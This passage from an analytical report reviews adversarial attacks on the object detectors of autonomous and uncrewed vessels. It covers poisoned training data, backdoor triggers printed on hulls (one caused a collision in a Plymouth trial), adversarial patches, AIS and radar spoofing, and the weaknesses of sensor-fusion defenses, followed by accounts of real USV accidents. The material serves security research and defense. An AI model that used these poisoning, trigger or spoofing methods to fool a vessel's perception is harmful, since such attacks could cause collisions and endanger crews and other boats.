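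The experiment used YOLOv5 and SMD-Plus again. Lee and Lee report that in one clip of 168 frames, evidently the attack's target, the model detected the vessel in every frame but always misclassified it. In another clip, of 528 frames, it failed to detect a vessel in two frames and made no misclassifications. Its mAP50 on the ordinary test images was 0.858, so a buyer who checked only that score would have had little reason to suspect the model.

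The attack succeeded in all 168 frames, but they come from one short clip, which would last less than six seconds at 30 frames per second. By the formula for clustered samples, frames that always give the same result count as one independent observation, however many there are. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can work against a chosen scene, but provides little evidence of how often it would work if the boat came back on another day, in different light and from a slightly different direction.

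The consequences also depend on how the ship uses the label. The poisoned detector still draws a box around the boat, and a ship has to avoid boats and ferries alike. Collision-avoidance software that uses position and motion might behave almost the same as it would with the correct label. The error matters more in a system that watches for pirates and treats ferries as harmless.

The same model found only 47% of the kayaks in the ordinary test images. For collision avoidance, this weakness is more worrying than the attack, which did not make the model lose any vessels in the 168-frame clip.

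The attack requires someone to get tampered images into a developer's training data. Lee and Lee assume this succeeds and do not test it. The assumption is plausible because labeled maritime images are scarce, so developers have a reason to download any new collection. A supplier that trains only on footage from its own ships would be harder to attack without inside help.

In *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025) report an attack variant that concentrates the changes on the parts of an image that most influence the model. They say it makes a YOLOv5 detector trained on the Singapore data confuse rafts with boats, but they give the share of rafts affected as 36.1% in one part of the paper and 20.7% in another.

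A more serious problem is that all 20 accuracy figures in one table by Ingle and colleagues are identical to those that Lee and Lee published in April 2023 for patterns calculated on the network AlexNet. The column for the new method contains the numbers that Lee and Lee gave for an older one. Ingle and colleagues do not cite Lee and Lee, and another of their tables gives different accuracies for the same methods at the same strengths. Whatever the explanation, the paper can't count as independent confirmation that poisoning works on maritime detectors.

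### Patches on a hull

An attacker can use a printed patch without breaking into a system or tampering with a dataset. Reifschneider (2026) tested patches as part of a port security study, *When appearance and motion disagree*. The study used cameras on shore, rather than on a ship, to detect hostile USVs. The results still matter for autonomous ships, which use similar detectors and could meet a boat with a patterned hull.

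Reifschneider trained two sizes of the YOLO11 detector and one RT-DETR, the transformer that also appears in the weather benchmark. The dataset contained 25,262 images from four public sources and a small new collection of USV pictures. Without an attack, the detectors found 91–96% of the USVs. Reifschneider then digitally added patches to the hulls, using colors and textures that a printer could reproduce, and simulated conditions such as glare, spray, blur and rough water.

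Bad viewing conditions can make a detector miss a boat even without a patch. Reifschneider therefore excluded images in which the simulated conditions alone had caused a miss. Lee and Lee's evasion experiment lacks this kind of control. The table shows the share of previously detected craft that the patch hid before any glare or spray was added.

| What the attacker has | Craft hidden by the patch |
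|---|---|
| The detector itself (open-box) | 18–23% |
| A detector of the same family but a different size | 18–29% |
| Only a detector of a different type | 5–8% |

These percentages come from only 33 to 37 images per detector. The 18% in the first row is 6 of 33, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 34%, so the 29% is no evidence that a related model works better for an attacker than the real one. In the lowest row, only two or three craft were hidden per detector. That fits the general expectation that attacks weaken as access shrinks, but it is too few to establish a rate. Severe glare and spray raised the patch's success by up to 22 percentage points, so an attacker could gain by choosing a day with those conditions.

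Reifschneider attacked only craft whose bounding boxes measured at least 32 pixels on the shorter side. The kayak 500 meters away is 7 pixels high, and a patch on it would be a dot of two or three pixels. A patch probably does little at the distances where small craft are hardest to see, but its effect would grow as the ship came closer and had less time to turn.

Reifschneider also tried 420 times to make the detectors classify a hostile craft as a fishing or recreational boat, without success. In earlier research on cars, a similar patch made a detector report a bus in more than 90% of trials. Reifschneider suggests that smaller targets and scarcer training images may explain the difference, but did not test either explanation. The attempts reused a few dozen images and one method of making patches, so a better patch might still work.

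An attacker who wants to look harmless can more easily disguise the boat as a fishing vessel or yacht, as attackers in the Red Sea have done. A disguise requires no access to a model or knowledge of how detectors work, and it can also deceive a human lookout. Reifschneider did not test disguised hulls on the detectors. For the rest of the study, he assumed that the disguise had worked and looked for another way to notice the boat.

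### Checking appearance against motion

Radar gives some protection against a patch that hides a boat. If a radar track has no matching camera detection, the system can raise an alarm. Reifschneider calls this a presence check. The check doesn't help against a patch that disguises a boat as another type, because the camera still detects a boat where the radar shows one.

Reifschneider's answer is to compare the camera's label with the way the boat moves. An attacker can repaint a hull but can't easily falsify a radar's measurement of its motion. The system checks the boat's speed $v$ and its closing rate $c$, the speed at which its distance to the port shrinks:

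$$c = v\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the boat's course and the direction of the port. A boat travelling at 20 knots has a closing rate of 20 knots if it heads straight for the port and near zero if it crosses in front of it. For craft that the camera labels as recreational, the system raises an alarm above a speed of 21.9 knots or a closing rate of 10.9 knots. Reifschneider chose these values so that about 5% of ordinary recreational approaches would exceed each limit.

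No public recordings of real USV attacks exist to test this on, so Reifschneider modified recorded AIS tracks of harmless vessels from one week on the US coast in June 2023. The first part of each track was kept, and the rest was replaced with a simulated attack on the port. Reifschneider used the AIS positions in place of radar measurements.

With the boat labeled as recreational, the closing-rate check flagged 94% of direct runs that began within four nautical miles at 15 knots, and 95% at 20 knots. The speed check flagged only about 12%, because many pleasure boats travel that fast, and most of those alarms would also have sounded for the harmless original. Accepting an alarm from either check caught 93–94% of the runs, but it also flagged 37 of 757 harmless approaches (4.9%). Among recreational boats, the false-alarm rate was 12.3% (31 of 253).

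Even these rates might be too high for a port. Suppose 200 recreational boats approach each day and one attack happens in a year. At a false-alarm rate of 12.3%, the port would get about 9,000 false alarms that year, or 25 a day. Boats that come close trigger false alarms more often. The closing-rate check alone flagged 31% of the harmless approaches from which Reifschneider built the simulated attacks. Guards who receive 25 alarms a day may stop taking them seriously, as might a crew whose detector keeps reporting wave crests.

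The checks can also miss a boat that approaches slowly or at a slant, because it can stay below both limits. But its trip then takes longer, at least 31 minutes from six nautical miles out, which gives people more time to notice it in other ways. When a boat approached at a slant at 20 knots and turned toward the port only in the last mile, the alarm typically came half a minute or less before arrival. On direct runs at 15–20 knots that began six or twelve miles out, the alarm came 15 to 21 minutes before arrival.

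Most of the protection in these results comes from measuring motion rather than from comparing it with the camera's label. When Reifschneider gave all vessel types the same limits, the closing-rate check still flagged 91% of the recreational runs at 15 knots and 90% at 20 knots. This is encouraging for collision avoidance, because a boat on a steady bearing at a shrinking distance is a danger however the detector labels it.

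The method would need changes to work on a ship. Unlike a port, a ship moving at 12 knots closes on even stationary objects ahead, such as anchored boats and buoys, so a fixed limit on closing rate would raise constant alarms. The presence check is easier to adapt. It would expose an adversarial patch on a steel workboat, which reflects radar well, but not a missed kayak that returns no radar echo. It would also raise an alarm whenever the radar mistook sea clutter for an object.

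Reifschneider warns against treating the detection rates as estimates of performance in the field. The simulated boats changed speed instantly and then held it. The runs within four miles came from only 56 recorded trips. AIS leaves out small craft without transmitters and lacks the noise and gaps of real radar tracks. The study also assumes that the system matches every camera detection to the right radar track, which can be difficult in a crowded harbor.

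### What the attacker must reach, and what the tests leave out

The experiments differ most in the access they assume. The table leaves out Ingle and colleagues, whose figures are too unreliable to compare.

| Experiment | What the attacker must reach | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee, April 2023 | The video between camera and detector | Single frames |
| Manasut and colleagues | The video between camera and detector | Single frames |
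| Lee and Lee, June 2023 | The developer's training data | Frames of two clips, one at a time |
| Reifschneider, patches | The outside of a boat, and a copy of the detector or a substitute | Single frames |
| Reifschneider, disguise | The outside of a boat | Simulated tracks, with the camera's error assumed |

A stranger in a passing boat could manage only the last two. For that person, the most relevant figure is the 5–8% in the patch experiment, or up to 29% if the ship uses a detector from a well-known family. The much larger losses in Lee and Lee's evasion experiment require someone who can already alter the ship's video. An operator could do more against such an attacker by securing the network than by improving the detector.

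No experiment passed an attacked image through a whole navigation system, including sensor fusion, tracking and route planning, to find out whether a ship would have turned. Reifschneider came closest by considering both cameras and motion, but the images and tracks came from separate datasets and were not combined in one test. As with the weather benchmarks, a rate of 29% over separate images doesn't show whether a patch would hide a boat for a moment or for the whole approach.

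Digital tests can overstate what an attacker could do at sea. A change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 would probably not survive printing, sea air and camera noise. Poisoning research has a similar limitation. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, note that most backdoor research adds artificial patterns to the digital input instead of using real objects in front of a camera. Trials on a real vessel, such as those at Plymouth, avoid some of these problems.

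The tests can also understate the danger, because a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Lee and Lee used only well-known methods with a limited range of settings, and they caution against generalizing from their results. Reifschneider tried one way of making patches. A successful attack proves that the tested model has a weakness, which failed attempts cannot rule out. In judging a ship's safety, the failure of all 420 attempts at relabeling should therefore count for less than the successful attempts at hiding a boat.

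These experiments also cannot show how often anyone attempts such an attack. Lee and Lee wrote in April 2023 that the risks to shipping were "not well-known because such adversarial attacks have not yet been experienced", but they cited no search of incident records.

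## Attacks and defenses tried on an uncrewed vessel at Plymouth

At sea, a printed pattern meant to fool a detector has to work in varying light, on a moving target, and through a camera that may have salt on it. In *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and colleagues at the University of Plymouth (2023) reported that several kinds of attack worked against autonomous vessels at sea, "with a range of lethality", and that the effects differed from those in laboratories. The group's next paper describes a trial that ended in a collision.

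*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) sets out RED-AI, a checklist for red teaming trained models. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Under RED-AI, the team agrees on the scope, gathers information, attacks the model, reports the weaknesses with possible fixes, and tests again once the owner has acted. The researchers tried RED-AI on a working vessel.

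### Bauza and the rule it followed

The vessel, Bauza, is 4.75 meters long, weighs about 1,400 kilograms and has a top speed of 5.5 knots, according to the University of Plymouth's *Uncrewed Surface Vessel (USV) Bauza*, the specification for a refit. The Royal Navy owns Bauza and lends it to the university. At full speed, it would take about three minutes to reach a kayak 500 meters away, compared with 81 seconds for a ship at 12 knots.

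An operator in a remote operations center normally steers Bauza over a satellite link. When the link fails, a program called the dropout protection module takes control and runs a YOLOv8 detector on images from the front camera. If the detector finds any object, the vessel stops and waits for the link to return. Otherwise, it continues its mission.

Under this rule, a false detection only delays Bauza, but a missed object is much more serious because the boat keeps moving toward it with nobody watching. Stopping is also easy for a boat of this size, whereas a large cargo ship travels a long way before it stops and would need software that can also turn the ship.

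Some trials were too dangerous for a 1,400-kilogram boat in a busy port. For those, the team put the same detector on a much smaller vessel, Yellow Tin, and kept manual control of the throttle.

Before attacking the detector, Walter and colleagues reviewed how the university had built and installed it. They found no defenses against adversarial attacks, no second type of sensor to back up the camera and no check on incoming images. The detector was a prototype, so these gaps are weak evidence about commercial ships, whose suppliers may have protected their detectors better.

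### A collision caused by a backdoor

The team altered the detector's training data to give it a backdoor triggered by a multicolored pattern. The trained model detected other vessels normally, but when the pattern was visible on a vessel, the model put that vessel in a class that the module did not treat as an obstacle. The uncrewed vessel therefore kept going and hit the other one. The paper doesn't name the vessel the module controlled, but it was probably Yellow Tin, since the team used smaller craft for high-risk runs.

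Lee and Lee's poisoned detector labeled a pirate boat as a ferry, but a ship would still avoid a ferry. At Plymouth, the false label removed the boat from the list of obstacles. Tam's *Securing our oceans* gives another example from the group's research, an image in which a detector labeled a warship as a person after an attack. Under Bauza's rule, that error would not have changed the module's response, because it stops for both.

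The collision is important evidence because the trial tested the whole attack, from the printed pattern to the vessel's movement, under real light and with a real camera, detector and steering. The paper's pictures also show the same poisoned model detecting the target boat when the pattern was hidden, so the model had not lost its general ability to detect that boat.

But the paper doesn't give the number of runs, the distances or the number of failures, so a single success could reflect a success rate anywhere from a few percent to 100%. The trial also provides little evidence about vessels that use radar or track objects over time, because Bauza's module did neither.

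An attacker would need access to the developer's training data and would later have to take the trigger pattern to sea. Walter and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training on clean images did not reliably remove a backdoor, which matters for suppliers that start from a downloaded model.

They also trained a second model to look for poisoned images in a dataset. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The share of false alarms would be higher in a dataset where poisoned images were rarer. The model is not accurate enough to clean a dataset, but a developer who found even 50 tampered images would know that someone had interfered with the dataset.

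After a real collision of this kind, investigators might have little evidence. The module steers only when the link is down, so no operator would be watching. The university's refit specification required a log ashore of at least the time, position, heading, speed, battery voltage and charging current, but recording images from an additional camera only "should be a possibility". A log with just the required entries would show the vessel holding its course until it hit something, as it would if glare had hidden the other boat.

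### Sunlight, pattern size and salt

The position of the sun strongly affected the backdoor. The model recognized the trigger more consistently when the sun was behind the approaching vessel, presumably because the light then fell on the side of the pattern facing the camera. With the sun ahead, the pattern would be in shadow and the camera would face the glare. The same pattern could therefore work in the morning and fail in the evening.

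The team tried patterns ranging in size from a sheet of A4 paper to a PVC sheet measuring two meters by one. Larger patterns worked from farther away, and bright patterns worked from farther away than marine camouflage. If the model needed a trigger at least 15 pixels wide, the camera from the kayak example would have to be within about 73 meters of the A4 sheet, turned sideways, or about 490 meters of the large sheet. A ship at 12 knots covers those distances in 12 and 79 seconds.

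With the small sheet, a working detector would have had plenty of time to find the boat before the trigger took effect. Bauza's module would already have stopped. A small pattern is more dangerous where the boat comes into view late, for example from behind a breakwater.

Salt on the camera housing and drops of water weakened both the detector and the attack. This is not a defense, because salt or water that hides the trigger may also hide the boat. Simulated drops had little effect on detection in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but those tests left out salt and used mostly large, nearby ships. The refit specification for Bauza included a second forward camera with a wiper.

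Walter and colleagues observed these effects without measuring them, so their findings show the direction of each effect but not its size. They suggest a further study of pattern size, printing material, sun position, sea state and reflections.

### Why laboratory results carry over poorly

In the RED-AI evaluation, the team also altered images digitally to attack the detector. In one attack, a change spread over the image lowered a boat's confidence score from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3, so the detector no longer reported the boat. In another, a patch added to a boat's wheelhouse hid the boat. That boat had scored only 0.57 before the attack, in rain, waves and difficult light, so the patch had to lower its score by only about half as much.

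Some laboratory attacks barely worked on Bauza's images. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing one pixel, but the team found this much less effective, and even changing 50 pixels had limited success. One reason is resolution, since one pixel is about a thousandth of a 32-by-32-pixel image, while 50 pixels are about one part in 166,000 of a 4K image. The task is also different, because a classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector searches for objects across it.

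An attacker would also need access to the live video and would have to alter it fast enough to keep up with as many as 60 images per second. Walter and colleagues judge that anyone with that access could probably take control of the vessel by simpler means.

The researchers consider a patch one of the most likely attacks because it needs no access to the vessel. An attacker couldn't see the detector's scores, but could watch the vessel's movements for signs that it had detected an object. The researchers tested the patch only digitally, on images. A different attack caused a collision at sea, but it would be harder for a stranger to attempt because it needs access to the training data.

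Laboratory tests also leave out sunlight, which can help an attacker, and the simple control rules that can let one missed detection cause a collision.

### A defense that compares the sensors

The group's main defense against these attacks is to compare the camera with other sensors. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) developed a method called Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR) in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*. It adjusts the confidence score of each contact according to how well camera, radar and AIS agree, and shows the new score to an operator in a remote operations center. It doesn't block any contacts or steer the vessel.

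The software starts with a picture that combines the camera image with the radar and AIS displays. Three YOLOv8 detectors then search it, one for each type of input. Each detector returns boxes, classes and confidence scores. Every contact goes through three checks.

1. **Multisensor check.** The software looks for a matching contact from another sensor where there should be one. An AIS report of a ship within radar range, for instance, should have a radar echo.
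2. **Position check.** The software tests whether the matching contacts are in the same place.
3. **Metadata check.** The software compares the length and width in the AIS report with the size of the radar echo. A reported oil tanker should not have the echo of a buoy.

For the position check, the software has to convert positions on the radar display into positions in the camera image. It uses a homography, a $3 \times 3$ matrix $H$ that maps one flat surface onto another:

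$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ w \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the contact's coordinates on the radar display, and $x'/w$ and $y'/w$ are its coordinates in the camera image. The conversion is never exact, so the software places a two-dimensional normal distribution around each contact and calculates how probable the observed mismatch is. Waves make this harder because, unless the software corrects for the motion, a three-degree pitch shifts everything in the kayak example's camera image by about 190 pixels, and the kayak is only 7 pixels high.

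The metadata check uses a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, to separate plausible combinations of AIS and radar sizes from anomalous ones. It is meant to detect an attacker who broadcasts a tanker's AIS report from the position of a buoy so that the false report coincides with a real radar echo.

Each check then raises or lowers the confidence score by a fixed amount:

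$$C_k = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ C_{k-1} + \delta_k s_k)\bigr)$$

$C_{k-1}$ is the score before check $k$, $\delta_k$ is the amount the developer chose, and $s_k$ is $+1$ if the contact passes and $-1$ if it fails. The minimum and maximum keep the score between 0 and 1. Walter and colleagues mention 0.3 as a possible amount, and the table uses this value for all three checks.

| Contact | Original score | After multisensor check | After position check | After metadata check |
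|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship that passes every check | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False contact that fails every check | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Real kayak that fails every check | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The false contact's score would fall to $-0.15$ at the last check, so the formula sets it to 0, as intended. But the kayak also ends at 0. The kayak has no AIS report to match, and if its radar echo is too weak to detect, nothing confirms its position or size.

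The paper also gives a second version of the formula, which adds up all three adjustments before limiting the score. A contact at 0.4 that fails two checks and passes the third ends at 0.3 in the first version and 0.1 in the second. With a threshold of 0.3, the operator would see it only with the first version.

### The cost for small craft

Walter and colleagues describe the multisensor check as penalizing a missing match only where one should exist, and nobody expects AIS messages from a kayak. But the formula allows only a pass or a fail. A developer could add a third value, $s_k = 0$ for "not applicable", which would leave the kayak at 0.6.

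The software would then have to identify the object as a kayak from the camera alone. If an attacker's patch made the detector report a false kayak, that detection would get the same exemption. It could also stay at 0.6 and might make the vessel stop or turn. With only these three sensors and readings from a single moment, any choice of $\delta$ either keeps both the real kayak and the false one or removes both.

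The choice should depend on how common attacks are compared with real small craft that only the camera detects. Suppose that in a month a vessel's camera reports 50 small craft that no other sensor confirms, and one false contact caused by an attack. The strict rule would give low scores to all 50 real craft as well as to the false contact. If software or an operator ignored contacts with low scores, the rule would make the vessel more dangerous wherever attacks are rarer than such craft, which is probably nearly everywhere.

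Two changes could reduce the risk of missing a real kayak that only the camera detects. The software could raise a detection's score when the sensors agree and, when they disagree, show a separate warning without lowering the score. The operator would then see a kayak with a score of 0.6 and the note "camera only". The vessel could also slow down to give the camera and radar more time, since a real kayak grows in the image as the vessel approaches and may eventually return a radar echo. Either way, wave crests would also produce camera-only contacts that the operator would have to check.

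The problem could affect Bauza as well as kayaks. Its hull is made of glass-reinforced plastic and is less than five meters long, so if its AIS transmitter failed, another vessel using the strict rule might well discount it.

### Results of the four DFCR experiments

Walter and colleagues collected their data with Bauza off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. They also describe sea trials of attacks and defenses, but the published measurements come from recordings of the camera, radar, chart and AIS displays. The team added the attacks to these recordings, so the measurements do not show how Bauza would have moved under attack.

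The main measure is the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - C_i)^2$$

Here $C_i$ is the confidence in contact $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the contact is real and 0 if it is false. A false contact with a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.49 to the sum, and one with a confidence of 0 adds nothing. Lower values are better.

| Condition | Detectors alone | DFCR | Other defense |
|---|---|---|---|
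| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | – |
| Changes spread over the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | JPEG compression: 0.195 |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | Training on patches: 0.199 |
| One spoofed signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | – |
| Three spoofed signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | – |
| Five spoofed signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | – |

The first experiment used 300 scenes with real contacts and no attack. The error fell by 29%, because DFCR raised the scores of contacts that several sensors had seen. However, the scores also became more spread out. The difference between the largest and smallest errors was 0.775 with DFCR, and no error can be below 0, so at least one real contact must have ended with a confidence of 0.23 or less. DFCR therefore pushed at least one real contact below 0.3, the threshold at which the detectors would normally report it. The paper doesn't identify the contact or count such cases.

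In the second experiment, the team used a closed-box search on 100 scenes to find changes, spread over the image, that would make the radar and AIS detectors report objects that did not exist. DFCR reduced the error by 35%, and JPEG compression reduced it by 61%. Adding random noise made almost no difference.

DFCR probably did worse here than in other tests because the attack targeted two inputs together. A false AIS contact and a false radar contact can confirm each other if they happen to lie close together. With DFCR, the average confidence in the false contacts was still 0.54, well above the threshold of 0.3.

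Walter and colleagues nevertheless see three drawbacks in JPEG compression: it helps only against this type of attack, its results varied more, and strong compression can erase small, distant objects. The last objection is plausible because JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and the kayak is less than one block high. But the experiment didn't measure how many real objects compression removed. Wang and colleagues found that compression did almost no harm, though they tested it on images with hardly any small objects. A fair comparison would count the kayaks lost with each defense.

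The attack may also depend on how DFCR reads its data. Its detectors process images of the radar and AIS displays. The NavEYE system reads AIS reports as numbers, so an attacker could not add a false AIS contact to it by changing pixels. A developer could remove this weakness by feeding AIS reports directly into the software.

In the third experiment, the team had open-box access to the camera's detector and made patches that caused it to report false objects. DFCR reduced the error from 0.254 to zero. Training the detector on 197 additional patches reduced the error only to 0.199 and slightly lowered the detector's normal accuracy.

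The formula helps explain the perfect score. The average false contact had a confidence of 0.50, so two failed checks at 0.3 each would reduce it to zero. Walter and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the lack of matching radar or AIS contacts for objects that were large and close enough for radar to detect. The result is strong evidence that DFCR can reject a false ship that only the camera detects, but it doesn't show that DFCR can tell a false kayak from a real one, because both might lack a matching contact.

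The fourth experiment spoofed AIS and radar contacts, with 100 scenes for each number of false signals. DFCR eliminated the error from a single false signal, but reduced the error by only 20% with three and 29% with five. With three, the average confidence in the false contacts was 0.69 with DFCR and 0.80 without it, so an operator would still see most of them as fairly certain.

Walter and colleagues explain that additional signals give the checks more information. This fits the improvement from three signals to five, but not the much larger deterioration from one to three. A simpler explanation is that a single signal has nothing to confirm it, while several may match by chance. The paper's summary figure of "up to 100% reduction" for spoofing describes the single-signal case. An attacker who can send one false AIS message can send three with little extra work, though creating matching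 radar echoes is much harder.

The experiments used attacks designed to deceive the detectors, but none tested an attacker who knew about DFCR and tried to satisfy its checks. Such an attacker might choose an AIS identity that fits the size of a real object nearby, or a type of object that radar often misses. The experiments also did not test JPEG compression against an attacker who expected it, and other researchers have made attacks that survive it.

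DFCR also increased the average processing time from 0.098 to 0.278 seconds on a powerful laptop processor and graphics card. A ship at 12 knots moves 1.7 meters in 0.278 seconds, so the delay hardly matters. But a small vessel with a weaker computer might have to process fewer images, and many false contacts at once could slow the checks further.

### Boats that an attack hides

All the attacks in the DFCR experiments created false objects, whereas the backdoor in the collision removed a real boat from the list of obstacles. Walter and colleagues expect that comparing sensors would also help against hidden objects and poisoned models. However, they left poisoning out of the study and did not measure the effect of a patch that hides a boat.

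DFCR's formula could weaken a correct radar warning when a patch hides a boat from the camera. Suppose radar still reports the boat with a confidence of 0.7. If the boat sends AIS messages, radar and AIS confirm each other and the score rises. If it doesn't, radar provides the only remaining warning, but the contact may fail all three checks and its score may fall to 0. Reifschneider's presence check uses the same disagreement between sensors as a reason to raise an alarm.

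A collision avoidance system is therefore safer if it treats a strong contact from any one sensor as a possible obstacle until someone rules it out. This brings back some of the false alarms that DFCR removes. An operator can quickly rule out many of them using live video, but not when the link is lost, as in the collision trial.

Recording disagreements between radar and camera would be useful even if it did not change the vessel's course. If the software stored the time, the video and the original scores whenever radar reported an object that the camera did not, investigators could later look for an adversarial patch. The minimum log in the refit specification would give them nothing to compare.

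### Attacks through the computers around the detector

Comparing data from different sensors helps only if an attacker cannot alter all of it together. Radar, cameras and AIS collect data independently, but that data may travel over the same network inside the vessel. DFCR combines the data into one image before detection, so an intruder who could change that image could add a matching fake ship to all three parts.

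A later Plymouth project, SeXTANt, focused more on the computers and networks that run the AI than on the AI itself, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *SeXTANt (Secure X Trustworthy AI Navigation)*. The University of Plymouth's *SAIMAS* page gives the project's funding period as July 2024 to March 2025. The project also produced an animation to explain the risks to people outside the field.

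In *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*, Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues (2025) describe their work for SeXTANt. They ran penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) on real AI software, remote operations centers and autonomous vessels, then combined the results into one case study of how poor security could lead to disaster.

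Such a case study is useful for finding places to add protection. It is weaker as evidence of how likely the whole attack is to succeed, because testing the steps separately does not show that they work in sequence. If an attack needs four steps and each independently succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about once in 16 attempts. Better security at any step, including those unrelated to image detection, would lower that rate.

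In August 2025, Marine Technology News' *Robosys Wins Contract For USV Integrated Maritime Autonomy Solution* reported a contract to install new software, Robosys's VOYAGER AI navigation system, on Bauza. The University of Plymouth lists radar, collision avoidance and protection against running aground among the system's features. A camera-only backdoor might have less effect on a vessel that also uses radar to avoid collisions, but that depends on what the new software does when radar detects a boat that the camera misses. Repeating the 2023 trial with the new system, and recording the number of runs and the distances, would test this.

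## Accidents and near misses involving uncrewed vessels

At Plymouth, the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, so they knew why the two vessels collided. After an ordinary accident, investigators have to work out the cause from the damage, witness accounts and whatever the vessels recorded. Seven accidents and near misses between 2024 and 2026 give some idea of what goes wrong in practice. None is known to have started with a detector's mistake, but in most cases no detector could have prevented it.

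### Two vessels without a working lookout

On August 7, 2024, the uncrewed vessel VICAR 602 struck a rowing scull in Baltimore while its anti-collision system was off for a test. A scull is a narrow racing boat that sits low in the water, so it is probably about as hard to detect as a kayak. But the accident can't be used to judge the vessel's sensors, because with the system off, it would not have turned the vessel even if the sensors had detected the scull. The cause was the test procedure. If a test requires switching off collision avoidance, a person has to keep the lookout and be able to stop the vessel, or the test has to take place well away from other boats.

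Three days later, a motorboat ran over a research USV on Lake Erie. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released its findings in October 2026, and Schuler (2026) summarized them in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*. The USV, a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48 owned by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was holding its position off Monroe, Michigan. Its software steered it back whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away, but could not assess or avoid traffic.

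A pilot was monitoring the USV from home. Its navigation cameras and video recording were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). About an hour before sunset, the 45-foot motorboat approached at about 20 knots. Its operator, who had six decades of boating experience, never saw the USV, which rose only about a foot above the water in three-foot waves. The collision destroyed the USV and threw the operator to the deck, causing minor injuries.

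Radar or AIS might have helped, but the motorboat was running neither, which the rules allow for a boat of its size. The USV's fiberglass hull would probably have reflected little radar anyway. The Maritime Executive writes that AIS would have revealed the USV, whereas Schuler writes that the AIS equipment typical of pleasure boats in the area was unlikely to detect it. Both may be right if few of those boats carry an AIS receiver.

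The NTSB blamed the USV's poor visibility and the pilot's passive monitoring. A detector on the USV could have helped with the passive monitoring, since a 45-foot motorboat is much easier to detect than a hull one foot high. At 20 knots, the motorboat took 49 seconds to cover the last 500 meters. If a detector had alerted the pilot at that distance and the pilot had taken 20 seconds to react, the USV could have moved ten meters aside at an average speed of less than one knot. But waves might have hidden the motorboat from a camera so close to the water, and the USV had no horn to warn the other boat.

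*Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) lists six NTSB recommendations covering safety standards, visibility and remote monitoring. The Coast Guard began drafting guidance on uncrewed vessels in September 2020 but had not published it when the NTSB finished its report.

### The collision at Greater Gabbard

On September 19, 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend was taking technicians to a turbine at the Greater Gabbard wind farm, off the east coast of England, when it collided with X18, a 4.58-meter USV surveying the seabed. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. Iceni Legend took on water through its damaged bow but returned to port with all six people aboard unhurt.

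The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has not published its final report. *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives basic facts but no causes. Investigators have finished their work, which included examining the ability of both vessels to detect and communicate with each other. A draft report will go to the parties for 30 days of comment. MAIB has not yet said what X18's sensors and software were doing, whether a person was watching its cameras, or whether either vessel tried to turn.

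CHIRP, a British program that collects confidential accounts of accidents and near misses, published a report that may explain this accident. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* names neither vessel, but its details match, so it probably describes the same case. The crew transfer vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see a low-lying USV. CHIRP considers this failure the main cause and believes the crew relied too much on their eyes and too little on radar and AIS.

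Glare may not explain why Iceni Legend's crew failed to see X18 from farther away. MAIB lists clear skies and a "sun low in the sky", but the collision happened at 12:13 British Summer Time, when the sun was about 39 degrees above the horizon, close to its highest point of the day. With the sun that high, the strongest reflections usually come from water fairly near the boat. Glare could still have hidden X18, depending on the waves and on Iceni Legend's heading.

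CHIRP also concentrates on the crewed vessel, although the COLREGs require both vessels to keep a proper lookout. Iceni Legend, at 22.4 meters, was a large target on a clear day. If X18 was running a detector, it's important to know whether the detector reported Iceni Legend approaching and whether anyone had time to act on the warning. The answer would matter for other vessels too, because X18's owner, XOcean, was operating 31 USVs, including X18, according to Riviera (2025).

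In this collision and the one on Lake Erie, a crewed boat hit a USV about the size of the kayak in the earlier examples. A large autonomous ship could also meet such a USV, and its camera would have to detect a low hull among waves, as the two crews had to.

### Software failures and a mistaken command in US Navy tests

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it at speed. Reuters revealed the collision in August 2025, using videos it had obtained. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it as a GARC made by BlackSea Technologies. The GARC hit a wave, rode over the Corsair's foredeck and appeared to keep going.

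A few weeks earlier, on June 23, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when someone accidentally sent a command that turned on the vessel's engine. The vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing the captain into the water.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, but the pause doesn't show that the software caused the collision.

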